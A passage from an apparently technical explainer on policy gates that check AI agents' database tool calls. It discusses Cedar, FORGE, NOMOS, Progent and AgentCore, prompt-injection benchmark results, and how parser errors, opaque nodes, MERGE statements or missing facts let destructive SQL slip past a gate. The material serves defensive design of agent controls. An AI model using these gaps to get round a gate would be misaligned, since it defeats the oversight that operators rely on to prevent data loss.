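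| Insert one new order | None | Deny | Allow |
| C, in a test database | None | Deny | Allow |

The fifth row is the most serious because that update has no `WHERE` clause and would cancel all 600,000 orders, which rule 2 was supposed to prevent. But rule 2 is a permission, and its limit of 100 rows works only if the gate denies whatever the rule doesn't permit. With a default of allow, rules 1 and 2 have no effect. The author would have to rewrite rule 2 to forbid updates that lack a `WHERE` clause or touch more than 100 rows.

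When the default is to allow, the rules form a denylist of forbidden actions. When the default is to deny, they form an allowlist, and the agent can do only what the rules permit. The last two rows of the table show the drawback of an allowlist, which is that the agent can't insert an order or clean up a test database until someone adds a rule for it. Users notice these missing rules quickly and complain because their legitimate work fails, but a rule missing from a denylist may go unnoticed until the agent destroys something.

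Cedar denies a request that matches no policy, while ai-tool-guard allows it unless an external policy engine decides otherwise. ai-tool-guard's documentation recommends a catch-all deny rule for production. The default matters because the library's rules match patterns in a tool's name. One example rule set denies any tool whose name contains "delete", "remove" or "drop". A tool called `run_sql` matches none of those patterns, so with that rule set and no further condition, the library would let it run any deletion.

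GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature of the software development platform, is unclear about tools that have no rule. A default matrix allows read tools and asks the user before running write or delete tools. The same page states that a tool with no rule configured at any level defaults to "Always Allow". Perhaps that applies only to tools the matrix doesn't cover, but an administrator would need to test it to be sure. By contrast, if a persistent error stops GitLab's service from resolving the rules, the design fails closed and the agent gets no tools.

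### Cedar at a gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for hosting agents, uses Cedar to check tool calls. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Agents reach their tools through a gateway that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway applies the rules at two points, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

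When the agent asks which tools exist, the gateway evaluates the policies with the arguments still unknown and leaves out any tool that they would deny in every case. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway builds a Cedar request from the user's login token, the tool's name and the call's arguments, and forwards the call only if the decision is Allow.

The token is more trustworthy than the arguments. In AWS's example, a rule on bulk discounts checks the customer's tier and the order quantity. The tier comes from the token, so the model can't change it, but the model supplies the quantity. The rule can limit the quantity to permitted values, but it can't establish that the customer asked for that quantity.

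This arrangement suits tools with a narrow purpose. The gateway treats `run_sql` as a single action with a string argument, so a rule can't test the row count or table list unless other software works them out first. A team using AgentCore for a database would do better to offer specific tools, such as one that cancels a single order by number. Cedar can only allow or deny, so statement C also needs an approval step outside the policy engine. AWS expects human approval to remain useful for critical operations but warns that relying on it as the main control leads to approval fatigue.

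An administrator can test new rules before enforcing them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a `LOG_ONLY` setting in which the engine records its decisions without blocking anything.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The gate can apply the four rules above to each statement on its own. To apply rules such as "read a record before changing it" or "delete no more than 1,000 rows a day", it also needs its record of earlier calls.

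An ordinary log is enough for one agent that works through a task step by step. With several agents it can mislead. If one agent reads order 1042 and another then changes it, the log contains a read followed by a change, although the second agent may never have seen the result. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* deals with this in a monitor named FORGE, which keeps a graph of events. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and an edge runs from an event to any later event that it may have influenced. The policies are in Datalog, a logic language for databases. In the style of the paper's rules, "read a record before changing it" would be:

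```
HasRead(e, r) :- ReadsRow(e, r).
HasRead(e, r) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasRead(d, r).
Deny(a) :- UpdatesRow(a, r), not HasRead(a, r).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first two lines define an event as having read row *r* if it reads the row itself or depends on an event that did. The third denies an update to a row if none of the events that led to the update read that row. The read and the update share the variable `r` because otherwise reading any one order would allow the agent to change every other order.

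The paper's main test of business rules used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Three models ran with and without FORGE and had the full written policy in their prompts both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of enforcement. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. A gate can help an agent finish a task because a refusal that includes a reason lets the agent correct its mistake. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

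#### Limits that earlier calls use up

A gate can enforce a daily limit of 1,000 deleted rows by keeping a running count. If an agent deletes 90 rows at a time, eleven deletions bring the total to 990, and the gate refuses the twelfth because it would bring the total to 1,080. The gate must add each deletion to the count before the statement runs. Otherwise, with 950 rows already counted, two simultaneous deletions of 40 rows would each pass the check and together exceed the limit. The count should also be kept per table or per user, because an agent could reset a per-session count, even unintentionally, by starting a new session.

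*Agenra* presents a policy language built around such budgets. Its monitor deducts a call from the budget before the tool runs and does not restore the budget if the tool fails, because a failed call may still have had an effect. For example, a database can commit a deletion and then lose the connection before it reports success.

When permissions have budgets, widening one can block a legitimate action and allow a forbidden one. Suppose a task may delete objects A and B once each, and the gate searches its permissions in order: first "delete B once", then "delete A once". An administrator widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. It can, however, use the second permission to delete A again, which the original rules did not allow.

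*Agenra* includes a check for whether a revision to the rules still allows every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. On 51 test revisions, the check approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that did not. The paper's authors wrote these revisions, so the result shows that the check works as designed on those cases, but not how often real revisions go wrong. The check also doesn't test whether a revision is safe, so it would approve doubling a budget, which preserves every old workflow but permits twice the damage.

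#### Temporary permissions

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) proposes that the gate can also record past approvals in a token. The policy engine issues a signed token for each acceptable request, valid for one action on one resource, and a second component checks the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call and requires the agent to hold a valid token for reading the account balance.

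This prerequisite is weaker than the Datalog rule above because it establishes only that the agent recently had permission to read a balance, not that it read one. For a database, the requirement would also have to name the individual record.

Suresh and Gao's engine also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. Every refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and every normal result raises it by 1% of its distance from 1. This is meant to restrict an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but it also heavily penalizes an agent that has been refused by mistake. The example permission for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. After one refusal the score drops to 0.56, and by their formula the agent needs 79 normal results to get back above 0.8.

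In their tests, no attack succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two sets of planted instructions, but they ran each condition only once. These attacks try to take over an agent, so the result is only indirect evidence about accidental damage.

### Where the rules come from

He and colleagues wrote their 98 rules by hand. Hand-written rules are easy to account for, but someone has to update them as tools and business policies change, so several systems use a language model to write the rules.

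One approach is to write new rules for each task. Progent, an earlier system that Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe as the closest relative of their own, checks tool names and arguments against symbolic rules. In its automatic version a model generates those rules from the user's request and updates them during the task. Yu and colleagues instead start from the organization's written policy and compile it once, before the agent runs. Their compiler, NOMOS, makes four passes:

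1. It parses the policy document.
2. A language model extracts candidate rules. The compiler repeats this step and keeps the candidates that recur often enough.
3. A program without a model checks each candidate against the definitions of the available tools, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. The compiler turns the surviving rules into a form that the gate can run.

The third pass was necessary. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another candidate required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. Structural defects of this sort affected 29 of the 79 raw candidates for an airline policy and 7 of the 53 for a retail policy. A larger model also produced defective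 rules, and 6 of its 91 candidates tested an argument that the tool doesn't have.

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench with a model of 26 billion parameters. Without the gate, 234 of the agent's 353 data-changing calls in the airline tasks violated the policy (66.3%). With the gate, 3 of 116 did (2.6%). In retail, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate, but the number of compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate removed mainly violations. The baseline depends heavily on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause. If a customer can confirm several changes at once, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate is 36.8%.

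They also ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same model:

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules written for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, rules compiled from the policy | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The comparison comes from the developers of one of the two systems, and with only 16 banking tasks, the difference in the last column is not statistically significant. But their explanation of the attacks that Progent missed is convincing. Twelve of the 16 missed attacks occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so a rule derived from the request can't specify the right account. The compiled policy permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or that are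 in the transaction history, however the user phrases the request. It also blocks the legitimate payment in one of these two tasks, because the correct account number appears only in the bill.

Designers of a database gate face the same choice. Deriving rules from "tidy up old orders" would require guessing what the manager meant, whereas a standing rule that holds deletions in production doesn't depend on the wording.

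### Checking the rules themselves

Declarative rules are simple enough for a program to analyze before anyone uses them. AWS's tool, Cedar Analysis, translates policies into mathematical formulas and looks for contradictions and redundancies. One of AWS's examples permits refunds only for a customer whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, which no customer can meet. Another permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which is always true. In a third, one policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers while another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the permission never takes effect. A similar analyzer found a permission in Suresh and Gao's banking policy that no agent could obtain.

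Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a rule set and report which actions became easier or harder to perform. This helps catch edits that look stricter than they are. In an AWS example, a discount excluded limited-edition products until an added condition narrowed the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. A limited-edition order for 73 units, previously refused the discount, would now get it. For the four database rules, the comparison would show that changing the default to allow permits inserts, schema changes and unlimited updates, even though the verdicts on A, B, C and D stay the same.

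Analysis of the rules alone can't establish that they match what their authors wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" and then implements it with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule is consistent and has an effect, so an analyzer has nothing to report unless someone also gives it a formal version of the requirement. A missing rule is even harder to detect, because there is no text to examine. Static analysis also can't check whether the facts that reach the engine are correct.

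Another kind of error appears only when the rules are applied to real work. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded sessions of an agent without a gate and looked for rules that refused calls in successful sessions. During development, this exposed a rule that had passed every structural check but refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in such sessions. The method depends on what the recordings contain. Yu and colleagues flagged a rule only if it refused at least 90% of a tool's calls, so they did not flag one that refused 83.3% of calls to a tool with only six recorded calls.

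Replaying a week of ordinary database traffic through the four rules would quickly show the missing permission for inserts. It would show a missing prohibition only if that week's traffic included a statement the prohibition should have stopped.

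## How does parsing fail, and how often?

The fact records for statements A to D all depend on a syntax tree. Sometimes the gate can't build a tree, which leaves its rules with no facts to test. It can also build a tree that differs from the database's, in which case its rules test the wrong facts. Both problems can occur with ordinary statements from agents that aren't hostile.

### Statement E

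Suppose the agent takes another approach to the old orders. It loads the orders worth keeping into a table called `orders_to_keep` and then proposes statement E, which removes every order that isn't on the list:

```
MERGE INTO orders o
USING orders_to_keep k
ON o.id = k.id
WHEN NOT MATCHED BY SOURCE THEN
  DELETE;
```

`MERGE` compares a target table with a source and inserts, updates or deletes rows in the target depending on what matches. Here the target is `orders`, the source is `orders_to_keep`, and the `ON` line matches their rows by order number. The `WHEN` line selects the orders with no match in the source. If `orders_to_keep` holds the 420,000 orders from 2024 onwards, E deletes the same 180,000 rows as C. If loading `orders_to_keep` stopped halfway, E deletes more than 180,000 rows, and if `orders_to_keep` is empty, E deletes all 600,000 orders.

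This is a routine way to use the clause. The PostgreSQL manual page *MERGE* gives an example that removes wines missing from a new wine list. Mullineux (2025), in *Unexpected Seq Scan's when using MERGE WHEN NOT MATCHED BY SOURCE*, quotes a developer who was converting several applications to it. The applications copy records from another system into a temporary table, then insert, update and delete in a single statement. His target table holds the records of several systems, so without an extra condition the deletion would remove the records of every system except the one just copied.

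The clause is fairly new. Dean Rasheed committed it on 30 March 2024, according to *Waiting for PostgreSQL 17* (2024), and PostgreSQL (2024) lists it in the release notes for version 17, dated 26 September 2024. It is also an extension to the SQL standard, so a grammar written from the standard would lack it. Before version 17, this part of PostgreSQL's grammar was, in simplified form:

`WHEN NOT MATCHED [ AND condition ] THEN { insert | DO NOTHING }`

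Version 17 added a second form:

`WHEN NOT MATCHED BY SOURCE [ AND condition ] THEN { update | delete | DO NOTHING }`

A parser built for the older grammar accepts only `AND` or `THEN` after `WHEN NOT MATCHED`, so it stops with a syntax error when it reaches `BY`. PostgreSQL 17 runs the same text without error. An old Microsoft help page, *This command is not supported by this provider*, describes the same situation, in which the syntax "cannot be validated, though the query may still run correctly". A syntax error from the gate is therefore evidence about the gate's grammar, but only weak evidence that the statement is invalid.

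The parser needs updating each time the database adds new syntax. PostgreSQL (2026) already lists a new command, `REPACK`, in the notes for version 19, and a parser for version 17 or 18 will reject it.

### What the policy engine receives

A syntax error is the easiest of four outcomes to handle, because it is obvious that something went wrong.

| Outcome | What the parser returns | What the policy engine receives |
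|---|---|---|
| Parse error | An error message | The raw text and the reason for the failure, but no kind, table or condition |
| Opaque node | A tree whose only node holds the raw text | A kind such as "command" and, usually, an empty list of tables |
| Limit reached | An error that names the limit, or no answer before the deadline | The raw text and perhaps the name of the limit |
| Misreading | An ordinary tree | A complete fact record in which at least one fact is wrong |

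**Parse error.** The gate in sqldbagent, a toolkit that lets agents query databases, refuses a statement if the parser raises an error. It returns the original text, the parser's message and the summary "Query failed to parse," but does not fill in a statement type or a list of tables. A gate could treat these missing facts differently, but its rules can at least detect that they are missing.

sqldbagent's gate parses statements with SQLGlot, a Python library that supports more than 30 SQL dialects and that Sangaraju and Vissa also use. According to SQLGlot's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for coding agents that work on the library, the parser falls back to a node called `Command` for SQL it can't parse, and this node keeps the original text. This suits SQLGlot's main purpose, translating SQL between dialects, because a translator can copy an unfamiliar statement unchanged.

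For a gate, the fallback is dangerous because the parser returns normally. A rule that searches the tree for a deletion finds none, and a rule that checks the statement's tables against a list of protected tables passes because the statement's table list is empty. Software that extracts table names needs special code for `Command` nodes. A copy of the code for Apache Superset, a data visualization tool, at gitea.hptrow.me turns the text of a `Command` into a `SELECT` to find the tables, and returns an empty set if the node holds no text it can convert. An empty set can therefore mean either "no tables" or "tables unknown", and the fact record should distinguish the two.

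sqldbagent's gate includes `Command` in a list of 14 node types that it refuses anywhere in the tree. Its lookup has a weakness, though. The gate finds each type by name in the installed version of SQLGlot, and if a name doesn't exist there, it skips that check without an error. A later version of SQLGlot that renamed a node type would silently remove a prohibition. In read-only mode a second check limits the damage, because the top node must be a query. A safer design would refuse to start if it couldn't find one of the 14 names.

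SQLGlot uses the opaque node for some statements it can't parse and raises an error for others, so a gate built on it has to handle both.

Parsers reject statements that are nested too deeply, because each level takes memory and enough levels could crash the program. Apache's SQL parser for the Rust programming language stops at a depth of 50 by default. A related parser, with source at docs.rs, reports "recursion limit exceeded" separately from errors in grammar or in splitting the text into tokens. The distinction helps whoever runs the gate, because raising the limit may fix the first problem but not the other two.

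pkg.go.dev's *sqlpolicy* (2026) documents a small library that splits SQL into tokens without parsing it and requires the caller to set a maximum length in bytes. The library fails closed on text over that length and on unterminated quotations or comments. A gate also needs a time limit, after which it must stop waiting for the parser. If either limit cuts parsing short, the gate should discard the partial tree, since the missing part could contain a second table or a nested deletion.

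**Misreading.** The parser misreads the statement but reports no error, opaque node or exceeded limit, so nothing alerts the gate. Rules for missing facts don't apply either, because every column of the fact record has a value. This makes misreading the worst of the four outcomes, even if it is the rarest.

### How often parsers fail

*Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (An, Mahathevan and Rigger, 2026) provides the most useful measurements. The researchers built a parser called SQLFlex and compared it with existing ones on 9,051 `SELECT` queries from the test suites of eight databases. Developers write test suites to exercise a database's features, including the rare ones. The researchers removed queries that a parser for their dialect couldn't read. Where several queries used the same set of keywords, they kept only the longest, except for SurrealDB, where they kept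 them all because they had no list of its keywords.

They had no correct trees for all eight dialects, so they used a round-trip measure. Starting from the original query *Q*₀, a program parses the query and prints the tree as SQL, then does the same to the result:

*Q*₁ = print(parse(*Q*₀)), *Q*₂ = print(parse(*Q*₁))

SQLFlex passes if *Q*₀, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are identical, ignoring spaces and parentheses. The established parsers only need *Q*₁ = *Q*₂, because by design they standardize some syntax when they print. For example, pglast, a Python package built on PostgreSQL's own parser, prints the type conversion `x::int` in the longer `CAST` form.

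| Test suite | Queries | pglast | SQLGlot, general mode | SQLGlot, mode for that dialect | SQLFlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1,207 | 100.00% | 86.67% | 87.99% | 96.88% |
| MySQL | 1,039 | 76.42% | 86.91% | 97.40% | 99.39% |
| DuckDB | 2,092 | 72.42% | 92.97% | 93.88% | 95.86% |
| ClickHouse | 2,485 | 47.00% | 68.61% | 94.00% | 94.67% |
| H2 | 358 | 81.01% | 94.69% | None | 97.86% |
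| CockroachDB | 1,369 | 69.98% | 70.93% | None | 95.06% |
| Cassandra | 150 | 74.00% | 76.00% | None | 100.00% |
| SurrealDB | 351 | 32.76% | 38.46% | None | 91.55% |

An and colleagues found that almost all failures from pglast and SQLGlot were parse errors. SQLGlot's PostgreSQL mode failed on about 145 of the 1,207 PostgreSQL queries, and most of those failures therefore produced an error that a gate could detect. The perfect score for pglast was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had already discarded queries that a PostgreSQL parser couldn't read. That score still supports using a database's own parser, as does pglast's drop to 47% on ClickHouse queries.

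The round-trip measure can't detect a wrong tree that produces the right text. For example, SQLFlex read `int2 '2'`, which converts the text `'2'` to a small integer, as a column reference, and the query still passed. An and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the PostgreSQL queries, comparing selected contents of the trees with those of pglast's trees, which they treated as correct. SQLGlot's PostgreSQL mode matched pglast's table names for 79.37% of queries, column names for 88.40% and joins for 86.33%.

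Table names matter most for a gate because many rules depend on them. Parse failures probably account for about 145 of the roughly 249 queries with a table mismatch. SQLGlot probably parsed the other 100 or so, but its table lists didn't match the reference. Some of these mismatches may reflect different conventions for what counts as a table, not misreadings, and the paper doesn't break them down. Even so, designers of a gate that takes its table list from SQLGlot shouldn't assume that a successful parse means a correct list.

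These figures don't measure the error rate of a gate on destructive actions, because the queries were all reads and came from test suites rather than from agents. Ordinary statements such as B and C use basic syntax that parsers have supported for decades, so an agent's everyday updates and deletions may fail far less often than 12% of the time. But `MERGE` and schema changes use parts of the grammar that these tests didn't cover. The study used SQLGlot 25.22.0, and the results may differ in later versions such as 30.0.3. Nobody has published the parse failure rate for mutations written by agents.

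The same study also tested statements closer to real work, 18,139 PostgreSQL `CREATE TABLE` statements from a collection of database schemas. SQLGlot's PostgreSQL mode found the right table name in 97.41% of them, but correctly identified every element the researchers checked in only 80.69%. This supports the guess that test-suite queries are unusually hard, though the results may not hold for statements that delete from a table.

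A team can measure how often parsing fails for its own agent by running recorded statements through the gate's parser and counting errors, opaque nodes and cases where the parser reaches a limit. Apache advises prospective users of its parser to test whether it supports the SQL they need. DataHub, a data catalogue that parses queries to trace where data comes from, includes the queries it failed to parse in a report during normal operation. Counting failures misses statements that the parser accepts but misreads. To find those, the team needs a reference to compare against, such as the database's own parser or a sample that a person has checked.

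### When the parser and the database disagree

A parser mismatch is a case in which the gate's parser and the database give the same text different meanings. An and colleagues illustrate it with this expression:

`3 * 2 || '7'`

| Database | How it groups the expression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL | Multiplies 3 by 2, then applies a logical OR with 7 | True |
| SQLite | Joins 2 and 7 into 27, then multiplies by 3 | 81 |
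| PostgreSQL | Multiplies 3 by 2, then joins 6 and 7 | 67 |

The symbol `||` means OR in MySQL, but it joins pieces of text in SQLite and PostgreSQL. SQLite and PostgreSQL also differ in the operator's precedence, which determines the order in which operators apply. An and colleagues report that SQLGlot gives `||` the lowest precedence in every dialect, which is wrong for SQLite. All three databases accept the same expression, so a gate can't detect the difference by checking whether the text parses.

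The mistake would be a nuisance in a query that prints a number, but in the `WHERE` clause of a deletion it could cause the gate to misjudge which rows will be deleted. The gate might parse the condition as selecting a single order when the database parses it as an OR that is true of every row. A row estimate from the database would expose that error, because the planner uses the database's own parse.

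The same kind of disagreement can arise elsewhere in a statement:

- **Names.** The word `OPTION` is a valid name in PostgreSQL but starts a clause in SQL Server. Even when both parsers recognize a name, it may refer to something different. A query can define a temporary result with the same name as a real table, and a temporary table can take precedence over a permanent one. *sqlpolicy* has a function that detects references to the temporary schema for callers that want to refuse them.
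- **Quoting.** SQL Server allows square brackets around names, even around a keyword used as a name. When An and colleagues tested SQLFluff, a program that checks SQL style, in its standard-SQL mode, it often failed on such queries. A failure is the better result here, since a parser that gave the brackets another meaning would return wrong facts without warning.
- **Comments.** Dialects differ on whether one comment can contain another. If the gate and the database disagree about where a comment ends, the gate may skip text that the database executes. Apache's *sqlparser-rs 0.56.0 Changelog* includes an entry to "re-add support for nested comments" for SQL Server, so the parser had evidently lost the feature at some point.
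- **Separators.** Semicolons usually separate statements, but the definition of a trigger can contain several of its own. A gate that splits the text at every semicolon would treat parts of the trigger as independent statements. *sqlpolicy* recognizes trigger definitions for this reason.

A write nested inside a read causes a similar problem, even if the statement is parsed correctly. PostgreSQL allows a query to begin with a named subquery that deletes rows, and the top node of the parse tree is still a `SELECT`. A gate that checks only the top node classifies the statement as a read. sqldbagent's gate avoids this by searching the whole tree for forbidden nodes, but it still misses writes inside functions.

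The rules can also miss E after a correct parse. Its top node is a merge, and the word `DELETE` appears with no table name or `WHERE` clause of its own, because `MERGE` allows neither there. The rule that holds production deletions checks whether the kind is "delete", so it wouldn't match E. The gate should record every action in a `MERGE` as a separate fact, so that it treats E as a deletion from `orders`.

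### Using the database's own parser

Parsing statements with the database's own code removes most disagreements about grammar, though the gate still needs the catalogue to resolve names. pglast's *API documentation* describes a package that does this for PostgreSQL through the libpg_query library. The parser's version must match the database's, because a package built from PostgreSQL 16's grammar will reject E just as an unrelated parser would, however well it did on the test queries.

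Upgrading the gate's parser before the database is usually safer. Until the database is upgraded, the gate may accept syntax that the database doesn't support, but the database then returns an error and changes nothing. Upgrading the database first lets it run statements that the gate can't parse.

Many databases don't offer their parser separately. An and colleagues say that DuckDB's, for example, is embedded in the database engine and would take significant work to extract. Teams with such a database often choose a parser that covers many dialects, but these parsers need constant maintenance. SQLGlot's parser is more than 20,000 lines long, and adding a dialect often takes over 1,000 more. Apache's changelog shows its developers still adding syntax for PostgreSQL, SQLite, Snowflake and Redshift in 2026.

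SQLFlex is designed to avoid that work. It first parses the query with a small standard grammar. If that fails, it prompts a language model to split the query into clauses or expressions the grammar can handle. It then checks that the pieces together contain every character of the original in the right order, and if they don't, it prompts the model to repair them. With this method, SQLFlex outscored SQLGlot on every test suite.

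For a gate, though, a higher pass rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model's guess may replace a visible parse error with a wrong parse that goes unnoticed. For example, `cb@w` in CockroachDB means table `cb` with index `w`, but SQLFlex read it as table `w` in schema `cb`. SQLFlex took 3.67 seconds per query on average, and one artificial query needed 94 calls to the model. An and colleagues describe the method as best-effort and leave correctness-critical uses to future work.

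### Running the statement the gate checked

A gate can discard the agent's text after parsing and send the database a new statement printed from the tree. The rules and the database then both work from the tree instead of interpreting the original text separately. This prevents several of the disagreements above if the printer omits comments and writes every name in the target dialect's quoting style. sqldbagent's gate returns regenerated SQL, after adding a row limit if the query lacks one.

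The database still has to parse the new text, and it can read it differently from the gate. Suppose the gate's parser groups `3 * 2 || '7'` as PostgreSQL does, but the database is SQLite. If the printer adds no parentheses, it reproduces the original expression, and SQLite calculates 81. If the printer puts parentheses around each operation, SQLite calculates 67, the value that the gate checked. The gate's reading may still be wrong, because the agent may have wanted 81.

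A printer can also introduce errors. After SQLFlex misread `cb@w`, it printed `cb.w`, which refers to a different table. Developers can catch some of these errors by parsing the printed text and comparing the new tree with the old one. The parser tests for the Materialize database make this comparison, and a gate could do the same for each statement before forwarding it. Like the round-trip measure, the comparison misses an error if the parser misreads the statement the same way twice. Printing achieves nothing for an opaque node, because SQLGlot has preserved the original text.

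### Accepting less SQL

Instead of trying to read everything the database accepts, a gate can define a small language of its own and refuse the rest. Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, describes a gateway of this kind for reading business reports. Its main purpose is to limit how much data an agent can collect over a whole task, which requires the gateway to work out which values each query draws on. That is only feasible for simple queries, so the gateway accepts a closed set of operations:

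- selecting rows with simple comparisons joined by AND
- joining tables on equal values
- grouping and totals
- unions of two branches
- basic addition, subtraction and multiplication.

The agent can submit a structured query plan built from these operations. It can also send SQL, which FactGate either converts to the same kind of plan or refuses. The gateway then generates the database query from the plan, so no text written by the agent runs. Unlike a general parser, the converter doesn't need to understand the full SQL dialect, because it refuses anything unfamiliar.

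FactGate refuses many queries because it accepts only a small part of SQL. After fixing the set of operations, Wu had a language model write SQL for 40 questions, and FactGate accepted 22 of the statements (55%). Wu attributes 11 of the 18 refusals to missing engineering, six to operations that would need new rules, and one to the model's output. The refused queries included some with OR, subqueries or outer joins. FactGate accepted none of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, and two of the 13 in another, the Star Schema Benchmark. In a separate study of 36 runs, an agent completed its legitimate task every time, with one refused request along the way, so an agent can sometimes work within a small language. Wu developed and tested the system alone, and only for reads. The paper's proofs cover the accounting rules but not the parser.

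For the shop, a language for deletions could limit each statement to one named table and a list of comparisons between its columns and constants. Statement C would fit this grammar. The gate would refuse E without having to analyze what it does, and the agent could rewrite it as a plain deletion. The grammar would fit on a page, so it would be much easier to check than a general SQL parser.

A typed tool, such as one that cancels a single order by number, goes further by removing SQL from the call. A developer wrote the SQL in advance, and the database receives the order number separately as a value, so the number can't become part of the command. The gate has no statement to parse, and its rules can check the argument directly.

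Developers have to build and maintain a typed tool for each kind of task, and an agent limited to these tools can't do anything they didn't foresee. A typed tool can also be too broad. A function that deletes all orders before a given date takes a readable argument but can still empty the table, so it needs a row limit like any other deletion. If `run_sql` remains available for unusual tasks, the gate still has to parse SQL.

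### A check inside the database

For tasks that only read, a read-only transaction guards against both parsing errors and functions that write. FactGate uses one in addition to restricting the language. The gate has to open the transaction itself and send one statement at a time, so that nothing in the agent's text can change the transaction's settings. The protection covers ordinary tables, but PostgreSQL still permits writes to temporary ones, and a function that contacts another system may have effects the database can't block or undo.

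A read-only transaction would stop E, but it would also stop B, so it can't be used for a task that has to change data. Permissions can still block E in such a task. According to PostgreSQL's page on `MERGE`, the account needs the `DELETE` privilege on the target table if the statement contains a delete action. The database checks this when the statement starts, even if the action would affect no rows. An account that can insert and update orders but not delete them can't run E, even if the gate failed to parse it and let it through.

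## What should the gate decide when facts are missing?

When a gate with an older grammar tries to parse statement E, it gets an error instead of a syntax tree. The label on the connection still gives the environment, and the session record still gives the person who asked. The rest of the fact record is empty:

| Fact | Statement E |
|---|---|
| Kind | Unknown |
| Target | Unknown |
| Condition | Unknown |
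| Rows changed in the target | Unknown |
| Effects elsewhere | Unknown |
| Environment | Production |
| Requested by | Operations manager |
| Another copy of the data | Unknown, because the gate doesn't know which table to look up |

A rule that forbids `DROP` tests whether the kind is "drop". If the kind is missing, neither that rule nor a rule that holds deletions matches, so E gets the default verdict.

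Suppose the shop's gate is a denylist that holds deletions in production, forbids `DROP` and `TRUNCATE` there, and allows everything else. Neither rule matches E, so the gate allows it, and the database, which can parse E, deletes 180,000 orders. The same gate would have held statement C, which removes the same rows. An allowlist that permits only reads and small updates would deny E, because neither of its rules matches.

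An allowlist can have the same fault if its permissions are broad. A team might give the agent one permission for all statements and then add prohibitions for the dangerous ones. The engine still denies by default, but the broad permission matches every statement, so the rules work as a denylist.

The code that supplies the facts can also contain a permissive default. In ai-tool-guard, a tool with no risk level counts as low-risk, so a rule that requires approval for medium-risk tools does not apply to it. One of the library's example rules requires approval after three failures in a session, but treats a missing failure count as zero. Another example rule is safer because it blocks administrative tools unless the user's roles include "admin", so it also blocks a user whose roles are missing.

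### Missing facts in Cedar

Every Cedar request has to name an action. The earlier Cedar rule took the action from the syntax tree, which E doesn't have. The gate can instead send `run_sql` as the action for every statement and put the kind in the context:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"run_sql", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"run_sql", resource)
when { context.kind == "drop" };
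```

For statement D, the `forbid` policy applies and overrides the `permit`. For E, `context.kind` doesn't exist, so the `forbid` policy's condition raises an error. Cedar skips any policy that raises an error, which leaves only the `permit`, so the decision is Allow.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about pitfalls in the language, describes the same fault in a network rule. The rule was meant to block connections to an administrative endpoint unless they came through the administrators' network. For other connections, the application omitted the `viaAdminNetwork` field instead of setting it to false, so Cedar skipped the prohibition and allowed them.

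The repair is to forbid the statement unless the kind is both known and harmless:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"run_sql", resource)
unless { context has kind && context.kind != "drop" };
```

The expression `context has kind` tests whether the fact exists. Cedar evaluates the right side of `&&` only if the left side is true, so a missing `kind` no longer raises an error. Instead, the exception evaluates to false, and the policy forbids E.

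The position of the `has` test matters. The condition `when { context has kind && context.kind == "drop" }` also avoids the error, but it is false when the kind is missing, so E would still run. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses this form to block a user when the login token has a username and that username is "suspended-user". If the token has no username, the policy doesn't apply, and the call goes through if any other policy permits it. This form is acceptable only if every token is certain to carry a username.

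Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty policy to 100 working ones could make an application deny everything. Cedar's response still lists the policies that raised errors, so a gate can override an Allow when that list isn't empty. According to Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation for a Cedar gate in a toolkit for building agents, the gate always denies the call after an evaluation error.

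A gate could limit the override to errors in `forbid` policies, since a `permit` that fails grants nothing. A mistake in the 101st policy would then do no harm if that policy were a `permit`. If it were a `forbid`, the mistake would block only requests that match the policy's principal, action and resource, because Cedar doesn't evaluate a policy's conditions for other requests.

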